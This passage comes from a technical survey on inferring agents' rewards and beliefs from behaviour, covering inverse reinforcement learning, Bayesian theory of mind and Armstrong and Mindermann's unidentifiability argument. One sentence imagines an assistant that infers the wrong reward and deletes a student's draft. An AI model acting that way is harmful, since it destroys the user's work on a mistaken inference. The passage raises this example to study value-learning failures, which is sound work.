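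The environments can also differ in their discount factors, as when two agents have the same rewards but different amounts of patience. A known deadline may also make it possible to tell the true reward from the rival. On the last step, an agent with the true reward has no reason to prefer either action, whereas an agent with the rival reward would still move out of A 73% of the time (with σ = 1).

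In practice, the environments need to differ substantially. If they are nearly the same, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

An experimenter who can design environments can learn even more. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that always acts optimally and has a state-only reward. Their experimenter may choose any transition model, and proceeds in two stages:

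1. Arrange the states in pairs and let the agent either remain in one state of the pair or switch to the other. Its choice shows which it prefers. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between remaining there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. Raise or lower the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent.

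The second stage is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for measuring utility, applied to all the states at once. With 1,000 states, it takes about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to measure the rest to within 0.01. What remains is the arbitrary scale and zero point. (In Cao and colleagues' result only the zero point is arbitrary, because they treat the size of the noise as known and it supplies a unit.)

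Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also studied one who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on some of those paths. A new maze in which x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4 can show that the agent likes y, if it goes there instead. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of the many versions they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. They recommend choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as they can, and prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

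### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

For a softmax agent in an unchanged environment, the ambiguity doesn't matter. Every reward in the set ranks all policies in the same order, so an observer could use any of them to train a robot for the same task.

Some changes to the environment are also safe. Suppose someone charges the two-state agent a known fee for moving. Including the same fee in both the true reward and a rival leaves their difference in the form β·E[h(s′)] − h(s), so they still predict the same behaviour. Without shocks, both predict that the agent will stop moving from A to B once the fee exceeds 1. Suppose instead that the change removes whatever the agent was getting in B. The true reward is then 0 everywhere, and the agent has no reason to move. The rival still gives 1 for moving out of A and no longer penalizes moving out of B, so it predicts that the agent will move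 back and forth.

Changes to the transition model are the most dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if the new model differs from the old one in even a single state, however slightly, rewards that explain the old behaviour equally well can come arbitrarily close to ranking the policies in opposite orders. Suppose an action leads to C or D with equal probability, and a rival reward adds 1,000 to the true reward for reaching C and subtracts 1,000 for reaching D, so the two changes cancel on average. If the chance of C rises to 51%, the rival adds 20 to the action's expected reward, far more than true rewards of about 1. Another rival with the signs reversed subtracts 20.

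The learned reward is just as sensitive to the discount factor. If h(B) = 1,000, and the observer learns the reward at β = 0.5 but uses it at β = 0.51, the agent will behave as if each arrival in B reduced its reward by 10.

These are worst cases that need huge rewards which happen to cancel. An observer can exclude them if there is good reason to think that the agent's rewards are moderate, but the observed policy can't provide that reason.

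Field experiments offer some evidence that well-chosen assumptions work. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model to Mexican families who were not receiving a school subsidy and used it to predict how the subsidy would affect other families. Rawat and Rust count the prediction as accurate. A subsidy resembles the fee for moving because its amount is known, although the observer also has to infer how much the families value money. The families must also have understood the subsidy, because if their transition model had been mistaken, they could have responded quite differently even if the fitted rewards were right.

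## Inferring beliefs and rewards together

The methods in the previous section assume the agent's transition model is correct. But people often act on mistaken models. They wait at a stop the bus no longer serves, or turn an unfamiliar shower tap the wrong way. An observer who allows for this has to infer the agent's transition model as well as its rewards.

The agent's choices alone supply far too little information to infer both its beliefs and its rewards. With n states and k actions, the policy has n(k − 1) free numbers, which are too few to determine even the nk rewards. The transition model adds another nk(n − 1) unknowns, and the discount factor adds one more. With 10 states and 3 actions, the observer would have to infer 301 numbers from 20. Rawat and Rust make a similar count and conclude that the observer needs further restrictions. Assuming that the agent's transition model is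 correct removes 270 of the 301 unknowns, which helps explain why the assumption is so common.

### A mistaken belief or a different desire

Suppose the two-state agent from the previous section now tends to stay in A and to move out of B. An observer who assumes the agent knows what its actions do will conclude that it likes being in A. But the agent may like B and confuse the two actions. In that case, it chooses "stay" in A because it thinks this will take it to B, and "move" in B because it thinks this will keep it there.

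The two explanations match exactly, even for a noisy agent. Let q be the agent's probability that an action does what its name implies, and let θ be how much more reward it gets in A than in B. With a discount factor of 0.5, the action that really leads to A has a higher Q than the other by

0.5 · (2q − 1) · θ

whichever state the agent is in. For an agent that knows what the actions do (q = 1) and prefers A by 1, the gap is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for an agent that has the actions the wrong way round (q = 0) and prefers B by 1 (θ = −1), and for one that is only fairly sure of them (q = 0.75) and prefers A by 2. The choices identify the product of (2q − 1) and θ, just as the umbrella choices identified only pL. Someone who wanted to help would need to know more, because carrying the agent to B would please the confused agent and annoy the other two.

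The confused agent must also be very slow to learn, since every time it chooses "stay" in A, it remains in A. Lasting mistakes are more plausible when feedback is rare or hard to interpret. If the agent does learn, its early actions come from a different model than its later ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches an agent that starts out acting badly and improves. It considers agents whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, and agents whose behaviour settles into the softmax rule. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

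### Bayesian theory of mind

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others a theory of mind. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled it as inverse planning. The observer assumes that the agent plans sensibly given its beliefs and desires, and uses Bayes' rule to infer both from its actions.

In their food-truck experiment, people watched animations of a hungry student crossing a campus. The campus has only two parking spots, but three trucks might come: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. The natural explanation is that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot, although that truck never appears.

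The model reaches this conclusion in four steps:

1. List the possible combinations of desires and initial beliefs, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each combination, solve the student's planning problem to find how likely he would be to take each step.
3. Multiply the prior by the probability of every step he took, updating his beliefs whenever a new part of the campus comes into view.
4. Rescale the results to add up to 1.

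A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the observer considers three possible favourites and three possible expectations about the far spot, with all nine combinations equally likely. The student does the sensible thing with probability 0.9, and walking past the Korean truck is sensible only if he expects to find his favourite behind the building. When he finds the Lebanese truck, he turns back with probability 0.9 if his favourite is Korean and 0.1 if it is Lebanese. If it is Mexican, the probability is 0.5, since either of the others could be his second choice. The results are:

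| Favourite | Expected Lebanese | Expected Mexican | Expected an empty spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Lebanese | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Mexican | 5% | 48% | 5% |

Before the student turned back, two explanations were equally probable, at 36% each: that he wanted Lebanese food and expected to find it, and that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find that. The turn distinguishes them because he has now seen both spots, so his choice depends only on his desires, whereas his earlier steps also depended on his beliefs.

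*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses the same kind of calculation to infer both an agent's goal and the state of the world from the agent's behaviour. The agent knows the state and the observer doesn't, so the observer gives a weight to every combination of a goal and an initial state, then multiplies each weight by the probability of each action the agent takes under that combination.

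In the 2011 version of the food-truck experiment, the model's inferences had a correlation of 0.90 with people's judgments of the student's desires and 0.76 with their judgments of his beliefs. A version of the model that assumed he always knew where the trucks were matched people's judgments less well. These results show that the model interprets behaviour much as human observers do, but because the student was a cartoon, they don't show whether the model or the observers would interpret real agents correctly. The inference also requires the observer to know what the student can see and to start with a short list of plausible beliefs and desires.

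### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added agents whose preferences change as a reward gets closer. In one example, someone looking for lunch ends up in a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café, although another branch of the same chain was nearer.

Suppose the café meal is worth 10 and a doughnut 4, and the agent divides the value of any reward by 1 plus the delay in minutes, a form of hyperbolic discounting. At the start, the café is five minutes away and is worth 10/6, or 1.67. The nearer doughnut branch is two minutes away and worth 1.33, and the one on the way to the café is three minutes away and worth 1, so the agent sets out for the café. When it reaches the branch on the way, a doughnut is worth 4 and the café, now two minutes away, is worth only 3.33, so the agent gives in and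 gets a doughnut. With an ordinary discount factor this reversal could not happen, because the values of the café and the doughnut would grow in the same proportion as the agent approached both.

Someone who liked doughnuts best would have gone to the nearer branch, so the route is evidence of temptation. But a doughnut lover who didn't know about the nearer branch would have taken the same route. The observer therefore has to consider ignorance and inconsistency together, and may need to watch several trips to tell them apart. An agent that foresaw its own weakness would take a detour to the café to avoid the shop. If the detour takes six minutes, the meal is worth 1.43 at the start, which is still more than the nearer doughnut is worth.

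Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with those of human subjects who saw the same choices. As in the food-truck experiment, the subjects observed fictional agents. Like the model, they explained the agents' choices by departures from optimal behaviour. The approach works only if the observer's list of possible biases includes the agent's own.

### Inverse rational control

The student was wrong about one parking spot, but an agent can also be wrong about how its environment works in general. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) infers such an agent's mistaken model and its rewards from the same record. The agent looks for food that appears and disappears at random in two boxes. It can't see inside, but each box shows one of five colours, and redder colours mean food is more likely. The agent can travel between the boxes, press a button to open one,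 or rest in the middle.

The agent can't base its actions on whether a box contains food, only on how likely it thinks this is. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the agent's beliefs as the states of a Markov decision process. The observer fits the process as follows:

1. Guess the agent's assumptions about the boxes and its costs for each action.
2. Calculate how an agent with those assumptions would change its beliefs after each colour it saw and each box it opened.
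3. Solve for its policy, using the softmax rule to allow for errors.
4. Use the recorded colours and actions to estimate what the agent probably believed at each moment.
5. Adjust the guesses to make those beliefs and actions more likely, and return to step 2.

Each round improves the fit, although the search can stop at a local peak. In their test, a simulated agent had these mistaken assumptions about the chance of a change at each time step:

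| Event | True chance | Agent's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The agent also overestimated how informative the colours were. With food worth 1, its reward was −0.3 for pressing a button, −0.2 for each step of travel and 0.2 for resting. Wu and colleagues recovered both its assumptions and its rewards.

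An observer can tell a wrong belief about the boxes from an unusual cost because the two affect the agent's choices differently. Suppose the agent has just emptied box 1, and ignore the colours. Three steps later, the chance that the box contains food is 37%, but the agent thinks it is 44%. After ten steps, the true chance is 67% and the agent thinks it is 65%. An observer who assumed the agent's beliefs were correct might conclude from its early returns to the box that pressing the button cost it very little. But a low cost would make the agent willing to press at a lower chance of food, however long it had waited. Its mistaken belief instead makes it overestimate the chance after short waits and slightly underestimate it after long ones.

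The method requires the observer to know the structure of the task and to assume that the agent knows it too, so that only a few parameters can be wrong. The observer must also see the same colours as the agent. If the agent misread some of them, the observer would calculate the wrong beliefs.

A later version of inverse rational control handles continuous movement. The researchers tested it on a firefly-catching task, in which the agent steers towards a target that flashes briefly and then vanishes. The agent must track its position using its assumptions about how far each movement of the controls takes it. The researchers estimated simulated agents' settings from up to 500 chases, each with about 5 to 15 recorded time points. The error fell with the square root of the number of chases, so four times as many chases halved it. These simulated agents, like the forager, followed the model that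 the observer assumed, so the tests are best cases for the method.

The forager at least updates its beliefs correctly given its assumptions. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) also allows for biased updating, such as an agent that is too optimistic about what its observations mean. It describes the agent by a planner, the procedure that turns its rewards and other characteristics into behaviour, and lets the observer choose which characteristics to fix and which to fit. Only six of the 14 types of method it compares allow the agent's model of the environment to differ from the real one. Each fitted characteristic is another possible explanation for the same behaviour, so the added realism makes identification harder.

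### Known rewards

An observer who knows what the agent wants can infer its beliefs from its actions. In the two-state example, if the observer knows that the agent prefers A by 2, a gap of 0.5 in the Qs implies that q is 0.75.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, apply this to people operating unfamiliar controls. Suppose a user thinks each press of a button moves a vehicle 2 metres, but it really moves 1. Wanting to go 4 metres, the user presses twice and stops after 2. An observer who assumes that the user understands the controls will conclude that the target was 2 metres away. Reddy and colleagues instead treat the actions as nearly optimal under the user's own model of the controls, and proceed in two stages:

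1. Give the user tasks with known goals, and find the model of the controls under which the recorded actions make most sense.
2. Keep that model fixed, and use it to infer what the user wants in a new task.

A computer can also use the user's model to help with steering. When the user presses twice, it can infer that they expect to move 4 metres and send the vehicle that far. Unlike the forager and firefly studies, this one included people as agents. The method inferred users' intentions more accurately both in simulation and with 12 participants.

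The first stage requires a known reward, and the second requires the user's model to stay the same. Both could fail if the user is learning. Someone who discovers halfway through that each press moves the vehicle 1 metre will start pressing four times, and a computer still using the old model will send the vehicle 8 metres.

Outside the laboratory, observers rarely know an agent's rewards, but sport is a possible exception. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues infer how professional tennis players think the direction of their serve affects their chances of winning the game. The study assumes that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0.

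Even with the rewards known, the observer in the environment with 10 states and 3 actions would still have to infer 270 transition probabilities from 20 numbers. Anderson and colleagues therefore also restrict the form of the servers' beliefs. Rawat and Rust consider both assumptions reasonable. The assumption about rewards looks safer than most assumptions about human desires, but it would make a server who was saving energy for the next game seem to have mistaken beliefs about where to serve.

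### Many goals under one model of the world

We can also get more data by giving the agent many different goals. Each goal produces a new policy, with its own n(k − 1) numbers, while the agent's model of the world stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policies of a sufficiently capable agent determine the transition probabilities of its environment to within a known error.

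Suppose the observer wants to know the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Begin with action 1, then take action a in state s ten times and reach s′ at most k times.
- Begin with action 2, then take action a in state s ten times and reach s′ more than k times.

After its first action, the agent can't influence how often a leads to s′, so its first action is a bet on the result. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes in ten is 38%, so an agent that knows this begins with action 2 when k = 2. The chance of at most three is 65%, so it begins with action 1 when k = 3. From this switch, the observer estimates the probability as about 3/10. More repetitions make the estimate more precise.

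The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent must be able to see the state and to get from any state to any other, since otherwise it might never return to s. It must also be deterministic and reasonably competent. For every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then, for n greater than 1, the observer can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

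√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.07. Reducing this bound to 0.007 requires n to be about 10,000. The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, with the same δ and n, the bound is 0.005, which is five times the probability, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about such events.

The theorem is stated for all goals, but its proof uses only a small set of them. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error was still low, and as the agents learned to pursue longer goals, it fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

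Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is less than 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin between the two ways of achieving each goal would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing, so this proof can't cover higher failure rates. Cifuentes also shows that for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternative sequences of subgoals are enough, and that using these goals makes the error fall faster as n grows.

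A second extension covers agents that can't see the full state. Its result seems too strong, because it says an optimal agent must know the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that after the first action, such an agent can move at random until it has done what the goal requires, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. This works because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

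These theorems recover the real transition probabilities because they assume that the agent actually succeeds. They don't directly recover the beliefs of someone who presses a button twice and stops short. However, Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, correct or not, if the agent is nearly optimal according to that model. This assumption is weaker than Savage's axioms, since the agent need not rank every possible act, but the observer must know the agent's goals. If the agent disliked action 1 for some other reason, it would switch at a different k, and the observer would mistake the dislike for a belief about s′.

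### Decisions under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows why it can be easier to infer what people want when they don't know all the facts. Hardly anyone would quarantine a traveller who had tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, whatever they thought about freedom and public health. The decision is more informative when the traveller has symptoms and no test result, because people will decide differently depending on how they weigh the harm of quarantining a healthy person against the harm of letting an infected one go free.

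Laidlaw and Russell study inverse decision theory, in which the observer infers how bad someone considers each of two mistakes from a series of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. She assigns a loss of c to treating a patient who isn't having one, a loss of 1 − c to failing to treat a patient who is, and no loss to correct decisions. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so she should treat whenever q is at least c. An observer who sees her begin to treat at a probability of 20% can conclude that c is 0.2 and that she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

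If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, any value of c between 0 and 1 would fit the observed decisions. To estimate c closely, the observer needs to see decisions about patients near the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions required is proportional to 1/(dε), where ε is the desired precision and d measures how common these borderline cases are.

The observer can still recover c if the doctor ignores some of the available information, such as part of the medical record, as long as the observer knows which information she uses. Under an additional condition, the observer needs only a list of possibilities for what she uses.

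But this method assumes that the doctor and the observer both know how the evidence is related to heart attacks, so it doesn't infer what she believes. If she overestimates the risk and thinks patients with a true probability of 20% have a probability of 50%, then she considers the two mistakes equally bad, but the observer would still report that she considers one four times as bad as the other. Uncertainty makes her decisions more informative about c only when the observer knows her probabilities.

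Hahn and Wei (2025), in *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about tasks in which people make judgments from imperfect perceptions. They prove that, under broad conditions, an observer can in principle infer from people's responses what they expected beforehand, how their senses encode what they perceive, and how much they mind different errors. The observer doesn't need to know the expectations or the encoding in advance. Earlier research often suggested that these three things could not be separated. In practice, recovering them reliably often requires data from several levels of sensory noise.

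An example shows why the noise helps. Two people see a line for a moment and estimate its length. Before looking, Cara expects about 50 cm and Dev expects about 60 cm, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Their perception of the line has the same standard deviation, so both give equal weight to what they see and what they expected. Cara minds overestimates and underestimates equally. Dev minds overestimates about three times as much as underestimates, so he lowers his answer by about 5 cm, or 0.7 of the standard deviation of his remaining uncertainty. For a 40 cm line, Cara's average answer is (40 + 50)/2 = 45 cm, and Dev's is (40 + 60)/2 − 5 = 45 cm. Their average answers match for every other length too.

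If the experimenter blurs the line enough to double the perceptual error, both people give only a fifth of the weight to what they see. Cara's average answer rises to 48 cm. Dev's rises to 49.7 cm, because his higher expectation now matters more, while his allowance for overestimates grows only from 5 to 6.3 cm. The blur affects expectations and attitudes to error differently, as the forecast and the warmer coat did for Ana and Ben.

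This inference works only if Cara and Dev combine their expectations with what they see according to Bayes' rule, and keep the same expectations and attitudes to error when the line is blurred. If they stop looking carefully at blurred lines and guess a round number, the observer will attribute the change in their answers to expectations or attitudes they don't have.

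## When the agent's way of deciding is also unknown

Every fit so far has assumed some rule by which the agent decides, even if the rule allowed for noise, temptation or false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming a rule. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, rational or not, applied to a reward function. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

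p(R) = π

and the observer, who sees only π, has to work out both p and R.

Suppose the two-state agent makes no mistakes, so it moves from A to B and then stays there. At least five planner–reward pairs produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes total reward | 1 for each step in B | Likes B and is rational |
| Minimizes total reward | −1 for each step in B | Hates B and always defeats itself |
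| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving in A or staying in B | Likes following this routine |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving in A or staying in B | Hates the routine and always follows it |
| Moves in A and stays in B, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |

Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner may be one that ignores the reward. Watching the agent in several environments rules out rival rewards when the observer knows the planner, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a planner that minimizes the negative of a reward does the same thing in every environment as one that maximizes the reward.

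A helper who doesn't know R can't guarantee a small loss either. Suppose it must press one of two buttons for the agent, and each button's reward could be anything from −1 to 1. Pressing the wrong button could give the agent 2 less reward than pressing the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann take a more general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

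### Why simplicity doesn't select the intended pair

Most of the pairs in the table look contrived, so an observer might hope to exclude them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits a policy can also generate it, by running the planner on the reward. The instruction to do this is short, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy.
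2. Another short instruction turns the policy into a planner that ignores its input, to which the observer adds a reward of 0. It is just as easy to write a reward that checks whether each action is the one in the policy.
3. The contrived pairs are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, which makes them about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward of the intended pair gives a pair of similar complexity with exactly the opposite reward.

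If a person's policy takes a billion bits to describe and each conversion takes 100, then every fitting pair needs at least a billion minus 100 bits, and the pair with no reward needs at most a billion plus 100.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these conversions are short. The assumption is mild, since negating a function or searching for the largest number takes a line or two in ordinary languages, but the argument would fail in a language that abbreviated the intended pair to a single 0. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting running time as well as length leaves the pair with no reward about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the contrived pairs in the table, but would admit others that follow a fixed rule in some states and a made-up reward in the rest.

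Explanations of similar complexity can still differ greatly in probability. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as likely as another. If the minus signs added 20 bits, the intended reward would be more probable than its negative. But it isn't clear that they add any. "Minimize the damage" is no longer than "maximize the benefit", and which of the two is shorter in a given language has nothing to do with what people want.

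The four steps show that the contrived pairs are about as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the intended pair is more complex, and their arguments for this are informal. A realistic pair would have to specify the size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers have more influence on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle questions people disagree on, such as whether the common choices in Allais's problem are a mistake. And nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, despite centuries of trying.

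These arguments are weaker than the proof. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to generate it might be to simulate someone with human wants and biases, which would make the intended pair among the simplest. Physics also allows contrived pairs, such as a "law" that merely lists everything that ever happens, and few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. But physicists use a law and its initial conditions together to make predictions, so two minus signs that cancel would do no harm. A helper, however, separates the reward from the planner and acts on the reward alone, so if the reward has the wrong sign, the helper will work against the person it is trying to help.

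### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which nobody is anti-rational. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, three kings and two tens. She loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. The cards alone make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call by matching his bet and comparing hands. She may want to win money, or she may want to seduce Bob and think that winning big would put him in a good mood.

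| | Thinks she has the better hand | Thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

Alice calls either because she trusts the cards and wants the money, or because she trusts Bob's manner and wants him to win. She acts rationally in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand. Asking her might not help, because people have good reasons to lie about both poker and attraction.

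If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read the code. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But reading the code helps only if a variable named "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, and the variables in a human brain don't have names.

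The ambiguity in this example is the same kind as in the example of Ana's and Ben's umbrellas, and more data could resolve it. For instance, if Alice saw Bob's cards before deciding, her choice would reveal which outcome she wanted. The ambiguity in the theorem is more severe, because no such experiment can distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite reward.

### Is a good predictor enough?

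Someone who only wants to forecast or imitate behaviour can ignore this ambiguity, because every fitting pair makes the same predictions. It matters to an observer who wants to help people do better than they would on their own. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and still misses the deadline. A good predictor would have foreseen this, but to help, an assistant also needs to know that the student wanted to finish on time and misjudged how long the work would take. If it attributed the late nights to a taste for short-term pleasures, it might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

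In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. More data couldn't help this observer, whose task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

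Accuracy, the usual standard for models in machine learning, cannot solve this problem either, because a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces their mistakes. To improve on the person, the observer has to decide which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. He accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

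### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible or what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could derive these assumptions from the behaviour itself. A later post, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues more briefly that preferences and biases together contain more information than the complete policy does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

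What people say about themselves can serve as evidence only if the observer assumes that people usually know what they want and say so. Speech is behaviour, so a complete policy already includes the answer a person would give to every question, and an anti-rational agent would give the same answers as a rational one. The assumption is sensible but has exceptions. People's statements about their values change with the order of the questions, and when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments about the right answer to Allais's problem, some changed their minds about what was rational.

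Philosophers proposed assumptions of this kind long before anyone wrote an algorithm for inferring rewards. Davidson's radical interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean, and can't find either without the other. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter treats the speaker as largely consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. He thought this assumption couldn't turn out to be false, because if a creature's beliefs seemed mostly absurd to us, we would have no reason to say it had beliefs at all.

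David Lewis, in his own "Radical Interpretation" (1974), imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to know what he believes, desires and means. Two of Lewis's principles correspond closely to the two unknowns in p(R) = π. The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, which restricts the planner. Lewis's version of charity requires Karl to have roughly the beliefs and desires that someone with his life history ought to have, which restricts the reward as well as the beliefs. This allows Karl to be mistaken, since someone with misleading evidence ought to form false beliefs.

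If A is a freezing room and B a warm one, these principles favour the first pair in the table. An agent that hates warmth and always defeats itself violates both. Lewis later added that charity should also exclude bizarre desires that happen to fit, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case wanting to live an even number of weeks. But charity doesn't settle Alice's case, because wanting money and wanting Bob are both ordinary. The charitable interpretation also depends on whose standards the interpreter uses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

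A wrong assumption can be harmful, and further observation may never correct it. Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives an example based on the ultimatum game, with a pot of 1. A responder rejects every offer below 0.2 because it resents unfair offers, which makes rejecting them worth 0.15 to it, and because it wants a reputation for toughness in later games, which is worth another 0.05. A rival model swaps the two values but predicts the same choices in every ordinary game, because only the sum matters. When a new proposer meets the responder in a game that both know is the last, reputation no longer counts. The responder will then accept any offer above 0.15, but the rival model predicts that it will accept any offer above 0.05.

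A proposer who starts out thinking the rival model is 90% likely will still think it 90% likely after a million ordinary games. Offering just over 0.05 then seems worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while a safe offer of just over 0.15 is worth 0.85, so the proposer makes the low offer and both players get nothing. With even odds on the two models, the proposer would have made the safe offer.

### Learning the planner from data

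Shah and colleagues tested how few assumptions an observer can get away with. Instead of choosing a list of biases, they trained a neural network to act as the planner. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The observer then keeps the planner fixed and infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
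- **The demonstrator is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents. The observer then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations with unknown rewards.

The demonstrators were simulated agents in mazes on a 14-by-14 grid with seven rewarded or penalized squares. Some were optimal and others were short-sighted, easily tempted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. To score a method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the reward it had inferred and measured how much of the largest possible true reward this earned:

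| Method | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Noisy but unbiased demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choices | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network that assumes softmax choices | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
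| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the networks only approximate good planning, and with an optimal demonstrator this lowered performance by about ten percentage points compared with the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility. Their averages are more favourable to learning, because the exact calculation did very badly with some of the noisy demonstrators.

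The version with no starting assumption had the same demonstrations and the same network, and it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes. The version that started near optimal predicted 64%, and the exact calculation only 26%. All these figures are low partly because several moves are often equally good. For this demonstrator, the better a method predicted behaviour, the worse its inferred rewards were, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

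All the demonstrators were simulated, so the experiment doesn't test whether real people plan the same way from one task to the next. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that they do, because people may have different habits and biases in different areas of life.

### Stances, and whether everything has a utility function

The third pair in the table rewards the agent for doing whatever it does. Such a reward exists for any behaviour, so even a stone maximizes a utility function, one that rewards lying still. This leads to the common objection that we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it maximizes some utility function.

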